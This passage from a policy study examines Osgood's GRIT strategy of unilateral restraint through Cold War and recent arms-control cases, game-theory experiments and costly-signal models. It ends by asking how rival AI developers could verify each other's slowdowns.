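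The Soviet violation did little harm to the United States, mainly because the United States had already decided it didn't want the weapons. A government that gave up weapons it needed because it trusted a treaty like this one would have been in serious trouble.

### Gorbachev's testing moratorium

On 10 June 1985, three months after coming to power, Gorbachev wrote to Reagan proposing that both countries stop nuclear testing. On 28 July he told Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop on its own from 6 August until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. He renewed the pause several times, and it lasted 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests. He abandoned it after an American test in February 1987.

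Gorbachev persisted, as GRIT requires, but persistence could not overcome the Americans' objections. They wanted to test a new generation of weapons they were developing, whereas Soviet modernisation had slowed. Some officials believed that Moscow had squeezed in an unusual number of tests just before it stopped, and Reagan told reporters that a mutual halt would prevent the United States from catching up. Others suspected that Gorbachev wanted to obstruct the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for defences against missiles, and a Soviet paper prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit suggests that they were at least partly right. In December 1985 Reagan decided that the United States would have to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, so it hardly mattered after that whether Gorbachev was sincere.

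Reagan made a counteroffer to let Soviet experts measure a test in Nevada, but Moscow dismissed it as a distraction. Even so, the two sides held six expert meetings on testing between July 1986 and July 1987, and measured explosions together at each other's sites in 1988. In 1990 they ratified two 1970s treaties that limited the size of underground explosions.

Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium laid the groundwork for the joint measurements by reviving the subject. That may be true, but the measurements developed from an older American idea. Reagan had proposed at the United Nations in September 1984, six months before Gorbachev took office, that the two countries visit each other's test sites.

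The moratorium did affect American politics. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest tests if the Soviet Union accepted the same limit, but it backed down shortly before the Reykjavik summit. Alan Collins, whom Bidgood and Revill cite on GRIT and Gorbachev, argues that Moscow's persistence began to reduce Western distrust.

Gorbachev's 1991 answer to Bush included a testing halt much like the Soviet one of 1985. Yeltsin extended it, and members of Congress from both parties responded with a bill to stop American tests for a year, which Bush signed in October 1992. By then, unlike in 1985, the Cold War was over and the United States had finished most of the weapons it had wanted to test.

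### The troop cuts of 1988

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev promised the UN General Assembly, without setting conditions, that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth, within two years. It would withdraw and disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. It would also remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft from Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union.

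NATO had worried for decades about a surprise attack by Soviet tanks, and the departing divisions were among the forces that would have led one. Satellites could track the withdrawal, and Western journalists saw the first tanks leave Hungary the next spring. The troop cuts reduced the Soviet threat to Western Europe, which the moratorium had not done, and this probably explains much of the difference in how people reacted.

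Western voters responded to Gorbachev faster than their governments did. George H. W. Bush took office in January 1989 and spent months reviewing policy, and several of his advisers suspected that Gorbachev mainly wanted to divide NATO. West Germans saw even less reason than before to accept new short-range nuclear missiles, and at its May summit NATO put off a decision on them. At the summit, Bush proposed that each superpower limit its troops stationed in Europe to 275,000, which would have required far larger cuts from Moscow than from Washington. In November 1990, NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft across Europe.

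Gorbachev needed to save money, so he had good reason to cut the army whatever the West did. His cuts still led a sceptical rival to bargain seriously, which makes them better evidence for Osgood's theory than the more famous withdrawals of 1991. Bidgood and Revill's study doesn't examine the speech in which he announced the cuts.

### Satellites

In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of missiles launched from Earth at satellites, and invited every country to make the same promise. Five months earlier Russia had blown up one of its own old satellites, scattering more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris and forcing the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter.

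By the end of 2023, more than 30 countries, most of them American allies and partners, had joined the United States' 2022 pledge not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. The General Assembly endorsed the idea in December 2022 by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China against. India, which had destroyed a satellite in 2019, abstained. Sarah Erickson, in the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, reports that 54 companies in 17 countries have backed the pledge and that Italy suggested in 2025 that governments consider making it legally binding. But the other major space powers had not joined when the study appeared in 2026, and the Assembly had passed only one resolution on the pledge. Russia, by contrast, has brought its own promise not to be the first to place weapons in space to the Assembly every year since 2014.

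The United States gave up very little when it pledged in 2022 not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. It had already shot down a satellite in 2008, and it kept its interceptor missiles and its freedom to develop other ways of disabling satellites. American forces also depend heavily on satellites, so they would gain a great deal if others stopped testing. Russia and China could easily see all this. The United States could detect a violation, since radars track the debris, but this doesn't help if its rivals don't want the bargain.

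Tong Zhao, another contributor, thinks Moscow and Beijing now resist a sensible proposal more strongly when it comes from Washington than from a third country. He advises the United States to let others take the lead, especially countries in the Global South. This might well attract more signatures, but it would also give up much of what Osgood wanted from an initiative, because a rival learns little about American intentions from another country's proposal.

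### Russia's offer on New START

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and was due to expire on 5 February 2026. On 22 September 2025 Putin said that Russia would keep to the main limits for another year on condition that the United States "acts in a similar spirit" (Liang 2025, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*). The Kremlin's spokesman confirmed that Putin had not told Trump beforehand (TASS, *Putin did not pre-notify Trump about New START extension — Kremlin*).

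Trump called the proposal a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and New START expired. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Trump wanted a better treaty. American officials complained that the old one left out tactical weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States, and did nothing about China's growing arsenal. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Moscow would respect the limits as long as the United States did.

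Russia would have given up little under the offer. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that both countries had planned their new weapons assuming neither would exceed the treaty's limits. Both could add warheads to existing missiles fairly quickly.

Verification was also a problem. Russia had suspended its participation in New START in 2023. Stanford CISAC's *Responding to Putin's Proposal to Extend New START* warns that the warhead limit is hard to monitor without inspections and notifications. The American government thought Russia might have exceeded that limit during parts of 2024, but the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* quotes its high-confidence judgement that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale.

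In spring 2026 the Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich wrote in the UN study's annex that both countries still seemed to be observing the limits informally. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, complained in Rossiyskaya Gazeta (*Гатилов*, 2026) that Washington had ignored the offer. He conceded that Washington had not officially announced any increase in warheads, but said it was ready to add them and to convert some aircraft back to carrying nuclear weapons.

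Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said that morning that the Chinese would stop building if the United States cut 2,000 weapons, which he called hard to do. The association's December editorial, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), reports that there are still no negotiations with Russia or China. The one-year period Putin offered ends on 5 February 2027.

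Both sides may therefore be holding back without having agreed to, and perhaps without trusting each other any more than before. Osgood's strategy needs a response that the initiator can recognise, and silence does not provide one. The offer also did not include China, whose build-up was one of the main reasons the United States wanted something different. Leading AI companies in two countries would likewise have to weigh each other's restraint against competition from rivals that had promised nothing.

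Stefanovich defends even offers that fail. In 2019, as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty collapsed, Russia promised not to deploy missiles of that range until the United States did. The United States, which accused Russia of already breaking the treaty with one such missile, showed no interest until 2022. Russia ended the pledge in August 2025. Stefanovich thinks the pledge slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat, but acknowledges the counterargument that Russia lacked the capacity to build the missiles.

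### Where the UN study goes beyond its evidence

Bidgood and Revill call their conclusions hypotheses, but they also give governments a list of good practices, some of which have little support in the study's three cases.

Approaching the rival privately first may help, but the relationship between the two governments explains the results of these three initiatives better than the amount of notice does. Nixon doesn't appear to have consulted Moscow at all in 1969, and a treaty followed. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan seven weeks before he acted in 1985, though he gave only a day's notice of the moratorium itself, and Reagan turned him down. Bush briefed Gorbachev on the day of his televised speech in 1991 and got a very good response.

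The study also recommends acting when both sides have reached a similar stage of modernisation. The comparison of 1985 with 1991 fits this advice, but according to the study's chapter on 1991, it remains unclear how far the state of weapons development influenced the initiatives.

The cases also give little support to the preference for steps that require sacrifice. Nixon and Bush gave up weapons that their own advisers or officers mostly didn't want, so neither case shows that a sacrifice wins over a rival. The 1988 troop cuts would have been a better test.

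The most serious gap is in the biological weapons case. Bidgood and Revill judge the US renunciation by the momentum it gave to the Biological Weapons Convention, and their account of its impact ends with the drafts of August 1971. They leave out the secret Soviet programme that followed, so a reader could easily take the case as a success. Any assessment of reciprocity has to include whether the rival kept to what it signed.

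They also conclude that a rival will read an initiative correctly only if a fair amount of trust already exists. This is probably right, but it is in tension with the fact that the study recommends such initiatives for a time of mistrust.

### What separates the cases

How much the initiator sacrifices matters less than how the step affects what the rival fears. Gorbachev gave up more with his nuclear testing pause each time the United States tested, but Reagan was unmoved. Gorbachev's removal of tanks, by contrast, changed the military balance that worried NATO.

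Visible restraint helped but was not enough to make rivals reciprocate. Other countries could see that the Soviet Union had stopped nuclear testing in 1985, and radar can track the debris from a destroyed satellite, but in both cases rivals had reasons to refuse. The hidden Soviet laboratories show that a rival may also appear to reciprocate without doing so.

The other side's politics probably mattered most. In 1985 Reagan wanted new warheads, and in 2026 Trump wanted a treaty that covered more weapons. An initiator can sometimes get around a reluctant government by appealing to its voters and legislators, as Gorbachev did, though it took him years.

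The ability to detect cheating mattered most after the rival had responded to an initiative. Other governments detected the Soviet return to nuclear testing immediately in 1961 and could respond, but they took nearly two decades to learn the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

| Step | Cost to the side that moved | What the rival could check | Politics on the other side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
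| Testing pause, 1958–61 | Moderate for all three governments | Explosions, but not preparations | Khrushchev faced a crisis over Berlin | Held for almost three years, then collapsed |
| US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Low; the weapons had little military use | Destruction of American stocks; neither side could easily check laboratories | Moscow wanted a treaty, and its military wanted the weapons | Treaty in 1972, with large secret Soviet violations |
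| Soviet testing moratorium, 1985–87 | Rose with each American test | Explosions, by seismograph | Reagan wanted to test new weapons | No matching halt; some effect on Congress and public opinion |
| Soviet troop cuts, 1988 | High in military terms, though they saved money | Troops and tanks leaving | Western voters were receptive, Bush at first cautious | Western opinion shifted and a treaty followed |
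| US anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Low | Debris from any test | Russia and China saw an American advantage | Many states joined, but not Russia or China |
| Russian New START offer, 2025 | Low | Missiles and bombers fairly well, warheads poorly | Washington wanted China and tactical weapons included | No formal reply; limits apparently still observed in spring 2026 |

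## What experiments and signalling theory say about when restraint is returned

The historical cases differ in too many ways for anyone to say with confidence what made a rival respond. Psychologists therefore tested Osgood's rules on people playing simple games, where they could change one player's behaviour and keep the rest the same. Subjects usually returned restraint if the other player announced it, carried it out and sometimes retaliated when exploited. Political scientists have since worked out when a government should believe a conciliatory act. Their answer poses a problem for Osgood's approach, because a first step can be so small that a hostile rival would willingly match it.

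### Two games that look alike

In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) use an assurance game, which they call a stag hunt, and a prisoner's dilemma that differ in only two payoffs. In both games, two players each choose whether to hold back or race. If both race, both get 0, and a player who holds back alone gets −1. In the assurance game, mutual restraint gives each player 2, and racing against a restrained rival gives 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint gives each player 1, and racing against a restrained rival gives 2.

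With these payoffs, a player in the assurance game should hold back once it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. A single exchange may be enough to make it that confident.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains more in any single round by cheating, even if the rival is sure to hold back, so restraint depends on what a cheater would lose in later rounds. Suppose a player who keeps holding back gets 1 in every round, while a cheater gets 2 once and then 0 forever, because the other side races from then on. If the chance of another round is always *d*, steady restraint is worth 1 + *d* + *d*² + …, or 1/(1 − *d*), which is more than 2 when *d* is more than one half. A player who expects the next round to settle the contest, or the other side to forgive everything, has no such reason to hold back.

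Osgood's rule about responding firmly to exploitation therefore matters more in a prisoner's dilemma than in an assurance game. A rival in a prisoner's dilemma gains by exploiting restraint, so the prospect of retaliation is its main reason to hold back. The rule is still useful in an assurance game because it protects an initiator who has misjudged the rival.

A rival may also prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, which game theorists call deadlock. Evangelista's account of the 1955 disarmament talks suggests that the United States was in something like this position, and Reagan probably was when he turned down Gorbachev's testing moratorium. Reassurance can't help in such cases, and retaliation only gives the rival the race it wanted. We can't learn from the laboratory studies how often deadlock occurs, because the experimenters set the payoffs so that both players would gain from cooperating.

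### People against a programmed opponent

Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick's *Inducing Trust* (1968) reports a laboratory test of Osgood's proposal. Pilisuk's *Experimenting with the Arms Race* (1984) describes a game based on the prisoner's dilemma in which players could ask to inspect each other's weapons before a move, and the other player could refuse. Some versions also allowed a surprise attack that ended the game.

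Pairs of real players did badly with these options. They tended to use inspections to deceive each other, and they launched surprise attacks out of fear even when these had virtually no chance of success. In two other conditions, subjects played against a stooge who followed either tit for tat or a conciliatory strategy. Both strategies moved subjects markedly towards disarmament, so this game gives no strong reason to prefer conciliation to simple matching.

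Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, found a clearer advantage for GRIT in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (1979). In the study, 96 subjects, half of them women, played 30 rounds against a simulated player. It cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds, which gave the subjects little reason to trust it. In the next ten it either continued this way or switched to GRIT, announcing a conciliatory policy and following it with some retaliation. In both cases, it always cooperated in the last ten rounds.

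Lindskold also varied whether subjects chose before, after or at the same time as the simulated player. A subject who chose second could exploit a cooperative move without risk in that round, and a government that announces restraint and carries it out gives its rival much the same opportunity. Subjects cooperated more with the GRIT player than with the control player in all three arrangements, and the difference lasted through the final ten rounds, when the retaliation had stopped.

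This is good evidence that GRIT as a whole can work on people who have had reason for distrust. But the GRIT player differed from the control player in making announcements, keeping to them and retaliating, all together. Other experiments separate the effects of these differences a little.

### What each part of the strategy adds

Announcements help even when the moves are the same. In *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, Lindskold and Finch (1981) gave some subjects a handwritten note from the simulated player after the tenth round. One note said in effect "If you cooperate, I will." The other said the player would cooperate because that would get both of them the most points. A third group got no note. Both notes increased cooperation, but the unconditional one increased it more, especially in the last ten rounds. The simulated player always cooperated in those rounds, so its behaviour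 at that stage can't explain the difference.

*Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma* (Betz, 1991) compared GRIT and tit for tat, each with and without communication, in a game presented to 80 subjects as an arms race. GRIT led to more cooperation than tit for tat, and GRIT with communication did best. Explicit communication also made subjects less likely to deceive the GRIT player.

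Announcements seem to win cooperation only when backed by a record of kept promises. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) matched each of 32 groups and 32 individuals with one of four strategies: GRIT, which combined a general statement of intent, specific announcements and some retaliation; a competitive strategy that used announcements to deceive; silent tit for tat; and cooperating half the time. GRIT won more cooperation than any of the others, from both groups and individuals. The result for groups matters because groups usually make the decisions in governments and companies, and earlier research had found them less conciliatory than individuals in some respects.

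In the last ten rounds, all four simulated players cooperated every time without announcing anything, and GRIT's advantage disappeared towards the end. Perhaps steady cooperation had won over the other subjects by then, or some people who had faced GRIT had noticed that exploitation no longer brought a penalty. The advantage did persist in the 1979 experiment, so it is hard to know how long GRIT's effect would last in a longer contest.

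The effect of retaliation is the hardest part of GRIT to isolate, because none of these experiments compares GRIT with an otherwise identical strategy that never retaliates. The closest is *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT* (Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais, 1983), which first sorted 87 subjects into cooperators and competitors. After ten rounds of mixed behaviour, the simulated player used GRIT, tit for tat or unbroken cooperation for the next ten. Both types of subject responded cooperatively only to GRIT. Unbroken cooperation, which subjects could exploit without fear of retaliation, failed even with cooperators. Tit for tat also failed, although it punished exploitation, which suggests that retaliation needs to be accompanied by something that makes its purpose clear to the other player.

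In *Modes of Conflict Resolution and Stable Outcomes*, Santa-Barbara (1971) reached a similar conclusion by studying pairs of real people. Pairs that settled into stable cooperation used what the thesis calls cautious trust, in which one player cooperated more often than the other as a signal but retaliated against uncooperative moves. Pairs that settled into conflict judged their signals badly, lacked firmness, or both. The players' strategies explained the outcomes better than their personalities did, which fits Lindskold's finding that GRIT worked on competitors too.

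An initiator that retaliates can still be exploited. Betz's subjects cooperated more with the GRIT player than with the tit-for-tat player, but they also exploited the GRIT player more often. Betz concluded that GRIT might need changes to avoid exploitation. An initiator that can absorb the losses might accept them for a better overall result, but a company with a narrow lead might not.

The experiments provide much less evidence about the "graduated" part of GRIT. As Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues pointed out in *War Hawks and Peace Doves*, the usual prisoner's dilemma only lets a player cooperate completely or defect completely. A player therefore can't begin with a small concession and enlarge it. Betz's game had six levels of cooperation, which is closer to a real arms race, but Betz compared GRIT with tit for tat, so the results don't show whether gradual steps work better than one large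 one.

### From the laboratory to governments and companies

The experiments used few people. If Lindskold divided the 96 subjects in the 1979 experiment evenly, each combination of strategy and order of play had 16. On the same assumption, the 1981 experiment had 16 for each note condition. The 1978 experiment had only eight groups and eight individuals for each strategy. Several of the best results come from one laboratory. *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies* describes a West German experiment with 41 players aged 15 to 21, most of them still at school.

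The bigger problem is that the games leave out most of what makes restraint hard. Players know the payoffs, learn after each round exactly what the other player did, and stand to lose only points. A government has to guess what its rival wants, may never learn what the rival did, and could lose a war. It also has to satisfy generals, allies and voters, who are absent from a two-person game. A company that holds back may lose customers to a third company outside the exchange.

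The simulated player was also unrealistically patient. It cooperated in all of the last ten rounds no matter what its opponent did, which no government would do with its nuclear forces. These experiments measure how people respond to an ideal initiator, not whether a real one would stick to the strategy after a few betrayals.

Laboratory and diplomatic evidence seem to conflict on whether conditional offers work better. Lindskold and Finch's unconditional note worked better than the conditional one, whereas nearly all the successful initiatives in George Bunn and David Holloway's review of the years from 1957 to 1972 were conditional. A student, unlike a president, can write "I will cooperate" without critics calling it weakness. The diplomatic record may also be skewed, since governments that rarely make unconditional offers will rarely see them reciprocated.

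In *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, Patchen (1987) reviewed experiments, computer simulations and studies of relations between states. Patchen concluded that the experiments and the studies of states agree that a policy of general reciprocity usually works if a government also uses unilateral initiatives to break out of periods in which both sides keep competing. This supports a more modest role for initiatives than Osgood gave them, as a way to restart cooperation within a policy based mainly on reciprocity.

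Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, surveyed members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, and found that costly signals changed how both the politicians and the public judged a country's resolve. So experienced leaders seem to notice such signals. But resolve means willingness to fight, and a leader who believes a rival's threats may still doubt its offers of peace.

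### How much a first step has to cost

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argues that trustworthy states can use costly signals to reassure each other and overcome mistrust if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation.

This condition is plausible because hostile and benign states lose equally if the other side exploits their restraint, but only a hostile state gains by exploiting others. A hostile state that holds back therefore gives up an opportunity that a benign state never wanted.

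In Kydd's model, two players interact over two rounds, with the main issue at stake in the second. Each player is either benign, with the preferences of the assurance game, or hostile, with those of the prisoner's dilemma, and knows its own type but not the other's. They choose at the same time in the first round, see each other's choice, revise their beliefs and choose again.

If the first round matters too much, even benign players won't risk holding back, and they learn nothing about each other. If it matters too little, a hostile player will also hold back, so that the other side lowers its guard for the more valuable second round. In between, only benign players hold back, so each player's choice reveals its type.

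Yoder and Haynes's payoffs show how wide this middle range is. Suppose each player thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is benign, and the first round is worth a fraction *a* of the second.

- A hostile player who races at once expects 0.2 × 2*a*, or 0.4*a*. One who holds back first, to exploit the other player later, expects 0.4 − 0.6*a*. Racing at once is better when *a* is above 0.4.
- A benign player who holds back first expects 0.4 − 0.4*a*, and one who races first expects 0.2*a*. Holding back is better when *a* is below about 0.67.

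So the first step identifies benign players if it is worth between 40% and 67% of the main issue. If initial trust is only 10%, the same calculation gives a range of 20% to 25%. Some suitable first step exists at any level of trust above zero, as Kydd says, but the range gets much narrower as trust falls. Two real governments would disagree about what a step was worth and could easily miss a range that narrow.

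This quantifies Nicholas Wheeler's objection to GRIT. If the first step is below a certain size, a rival's response is weak evidence of good intentions, because a rival planning a betrayal would also respond.

Offensive realists, a school of international relations scholars, argue that states must assume the worst about each other because an act of restraint large enough to be believed is almost always too dangerous for a nervous state to take. Yoder and Haynes tested this by giving people in a laboratory the incentives in Kydd's model.

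The results support each side in part. Benign players were best at recognising each other and cooperating when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd predicted, but the effect was much weaker than his model implies. Even the most credible signals left players quite uncertain, and pairs of benign players often competed needlessly. Low initial trust also reduced cooperation substantially, although in Kydd's theory players can compensate for it by lowering the first-round stakes. Yoder and Haynes conclude that signalling eases the security dilemma but does not remove it.

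This is mixed news for GRIT. Initiatives are most needed where trust is lowest, but people there are also the least likely to believe they are sincere.

### Four ways to pay for a signal

A signal can be costly in several ways, and some suit a cautious initiator better than others. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) classifies costs by whether the sender incurs them now or later, and by whether the amount depends on the sender keeping its word.

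| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, with no way to recover the cost | Bush destroys nuclear artillery shells, whatever Moscow does |
| Reducible | Now, but the sender recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | A government builds a plant for dismantling warheads, which is useful only if it dismantles them |
| Instalment | Later, even if nobody challenges the sender | Gorbachev's laboratories lose more test data with each month of the moratorium |
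| Tied hands | Later, and only if the sender breaks its word | Kennedy promises in public not to be the first to resume atmospheric tests |

Many real signals are of several kinds at once. Quek's example is a nuclear base that the United States builds in another country to show that it would defend that country. Construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an instalment cost. Quek cites Defense Department figures of about $384 million in total for the special facilities that hold nuclear weapons at existing airbases, and estimates that maintaining a base with 20 warheads would cost about $260 million a year. Spending on upkeep would exceed the construction cost within two years. The United States also takes on the risk of an accident or of losing control of a weapon, which may impress an observer more than the money.

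If the sender can stop incurring instalment costs, the rival has to guess how long it will continue, as Washington did during Gorbachev's testing pause. Sunk costs don't have this weakness. A company that holds back a model sends the same kind of signal as Gorbachev's pause, because its loss grows the longer competitors sell theirs.

Quek then tested how people judge each type. Sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low.

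If this result holds for restraint, most of the small first steps in a GRIT programme would do little to convince a rival. But the initiator could begin by paying for something it will need only if it goes on to larger steps. An AI developer, for instance, could build the secure workspace and logging systems that outside evaluators would use during a slowdown, and most of that money would be wasted if it never let them in. Quek writes mainly about threats and commitments to fight, though, so applying the result to restraint would need testing.

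### From a small answer to a large one

An invented example shows how an exchange of steps could change a government's decision. Suppose the government values mutual restraint at 4, racing while the rival holds back at 3, a mutual race at 0, and holding back while the rival races at −6. A cooperative rival will hold back if the government does, while a hostile one always races. If the rival is cooperative with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 6, and racing is worth 3*p*. Restraint is better only when *p* exceeds 6/7, or about 86%.

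This is an assurance game, but being exploited is so costly that the government needs to be nearly sure of its rival.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is cooperative. It announces a small step, which 90% of cooperative rivals would answer and 30% of hostile ones would answer to look cooperative. Out of 100 rivals, 50 of each kind, 45 cooperative and 15 hostile ones would respond. If this rival responds, the chance that it is cooperative rises to 45 out of 60, or 75%, which is still too low for the government to hold back on the main issue. The government then takes a larger step, which 90% of cooperative rivals would answer but only 10% of hostile ones would, because answering now requires them to give up more. A response raises the chance from 75% to 0.675/(0.675 + 0.025), or about 96%, and the government can safely hold back on the main issue.

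| Step | Starting belief | If the rival answers | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Larger, after an answer to the small one | 75% | 96% | 25% |
| Any size, with answers out of sight | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The government could have skipped the small step, since a single response to the larger one would have raised its confidence that the rival is not hostile from 50% to 90%, which is enough. But it would then have made the larger concession to a hostile rival half the time. Waiting for an answer to the small step cuts that risk to a quarter.

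After one unanswered offer, the chance that the rival is cooperative falls to 12.5%. Osgood's advice to keep trying makes sense here, since 10% of cooperative rivals miss the first offer, but the rival has to answer two further small steps to bring that chance back to about 56%.

These numbers hold only if hostile rivals don't anticipate the plan. Once they realise that a small response brings a large concession, more of them will respond. If 80% of them responded to the first step, a response would raise the government's belief that its rival isn't hostile only from 50% to 53%.

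Now suppose that the rival would respond somewhere the government can't look, such as inside a laboratory. The government sees nothing whether the rival is cooperative or hostile, so its belief that the rival is cooperative stays at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 50%, however many steps it takes. At 50%, holding back is worth −1 and racing is worth 1.5, so the government races. A rival's unsupported statement that it has held back doesn't change the belief either, if a hostile rival would make the same statement.

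Partial visibility is much better than none. If the government can detect half of all genuine answers and never mistakes anything else for one, detecting an answer still raises its belief to 75%. But it will detect one only 30% of the time, compared with 60% under full visibility, and seeing no answer lowers its belief to about 39% instead of 12.5%, because the rival may have answered unseen.

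## Can rivals see that an AI developer is holding back?

Outsiders can easily see some kinds of restraint by an AI developer, but mostly the kinds that slow it down least. They notice when a company delays a release, but few would notice if it stopped a training run or if its researchers agreed not to use a new model for a month.

A third party might be able to check whether an AI developer is holding back, a possibility that the secrecy objection to using GRIT in AI leaves out. The objection, which is partly right, holds that rivals never get a good reason to respond to a company's restraint, because the restraint that matters most happens inside the company, where they can't see it. If the company announced that it had stopped, rivals couldn't rely on the announcement, since a cheating company would say the same thing. If it let rivals inspect, they would learn how it trains its models.

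### What outsiders can see

Releases are the easiest events to observe, because the date is public and customers and independent testers can try the model. A missing release is much harder to interpret. From outside, a company that withholds a finished model out of caution looks the same as one whose model isn't ready, or one that is keeping the model for its own researchers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that the company's most capable model on 15 July was "Model 2", which it used only internally and rated slightly more capable overall than its Claude Mythos 5. Competitors know this because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

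Published evaluations have a similar limit. METR lists tests it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. A rival can learn from such tests how capable a model is, but not how long the developer has had it or what is coming next.

Data centres are hard to hide because thousands of advanced chips need a great deal of power and cooling. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, considers computing resources moderately transparent for this reason. Outsiders can also estimate capacity from chip purchases, since only a few firms supply the best chips. But neither the buildings nor the purchases show what the developer does with the chips.

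A rival has better reason to believe a securities filing than a blog post, because a company that misleads investors risks lawsuits. The news site Infobae reported in October that, according to Anthropic's filing that month for its share sale, Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of Anthropic's conduct compiled by Calvin, an AI safety advocate. The list includes $500 billion in compute deals, an in-house chip team and massive use of compute to speed up the company's own research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. If so, they also show that such signs change slowly, because companies order computing capacity long before they use it. A developer that began holding back in September would still appear to be racing, judging by its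 contracts.

In November, OpenAI published a more direct measure, data on how well successive base models predicted unseen text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called this an excellent sign. METR calculated from the data that prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A rival could spot a real slowdown in such data if OpenAI kept publishing it and included unreleased models, but OpenAI can stop publishing at any time.

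### What stays inside

From outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one serving customers. Suppose a company has a million chips, each doing a thousand trillion useful operations a second. A tenth of them could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in 10 million seconds, or about 116 days, while the rest served customers. If the company stopped that run, its electricity use would fall by roughly a tenth, or not at all if it gave the chips other work.

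Better algorithms are even harder to see. If a company's researchers reach the same result with half the operations, its models can improve as if it had doubled its compute, even while it holds compute steady and publishes the figure.

Outsiders also know little about how companies use models internally. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a warning from research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning that companies have often not deployed safeguards on internal models. Customers can test whether a released model refuses a dangerous request, but outsiders can't test a model that only staff use.

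Most of what outsiders know about the pace of internal work comes from people with special access. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in early November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. Amodei hadn't called for pacing until September, and had said that it didn't mean halting training, so the report doesn't prove that he broke a promise. But a competitor who had read only his essay might have been quite wrong about what was happening at his company.

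A rival's ability to check restraint depends heavily on the measure:

| Measure | Who could check it | How a cheat would hide | How quickly the developer or state could undo it | A matching step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postponed release | Anyone, if the company has named the model and the date | Keep using the model in research, or present an unfinished model as a cautious delay | Days | A similar delay to a model of similar strength |
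| Paused training | Staff, embedded evaluators, perhaps a cloud provider hosting the run | Relabel the run or move it to another data centre | Days, from saved weights | A pause of the same length in the rival's largest run |
| Compute cap | Evaluators with chip records; satellites can check only buildings | Split the run, rent chips elsewhere, or train more efficiently | Days if the chips stand idle; a year or more if the company cancelled a building | The same cap, or one adjusted to the rival's stock of chips |
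| Delay before internal use | People who can read internal access logs | Give a few researchers a near-copy under another name | Minutes | The same wait for the rival's next model |
| Outside evaluators | Anyone can confirm they are there; only they know what they see | Keep them away from some projects, or redact their findings | Days, but the evaluators could tell everyone | Evaluators at the rival on the same terms |
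| Limits built into chips | Chipmakers, and inspectors who test samples | Use older chips, or disable the limit | Years if the limit is in the hardware; quickly if a licence code lifts it | The same limit from the rival state's chipmakers |

### Why proof gives away secrets

States rarely solve this kind of problem by letting rivals inspect them. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, quoted in Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, explain this by arguing that transparency assures one side that the other is complying, but "might also reveal vulnerabilities" that the first side could exploit in an arms race or a war.

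The side doing the checking needs a minimum amount of access before it will believe the other is complying. The side under inspection can tolerate access only up to the point where the access would harm it more than the agreement would help it. If the minimum is above that limit, they won't reach an agreement, even if both would prefer mutual restraint and neither means to cheat. Khrushchev, for example, feared that inspectors would discover Soviet weakness.

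How much a state must reveal to show its restraint depends partly on the technology. Daley cites a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between missiles in silos and biological weapons. Silos are large, stay where they are and serve one purpose, so a state can count its rival's silos from a distance. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. An inspector has to go inside to find out which, and may see commercial processes that have nothing to do with weapons.

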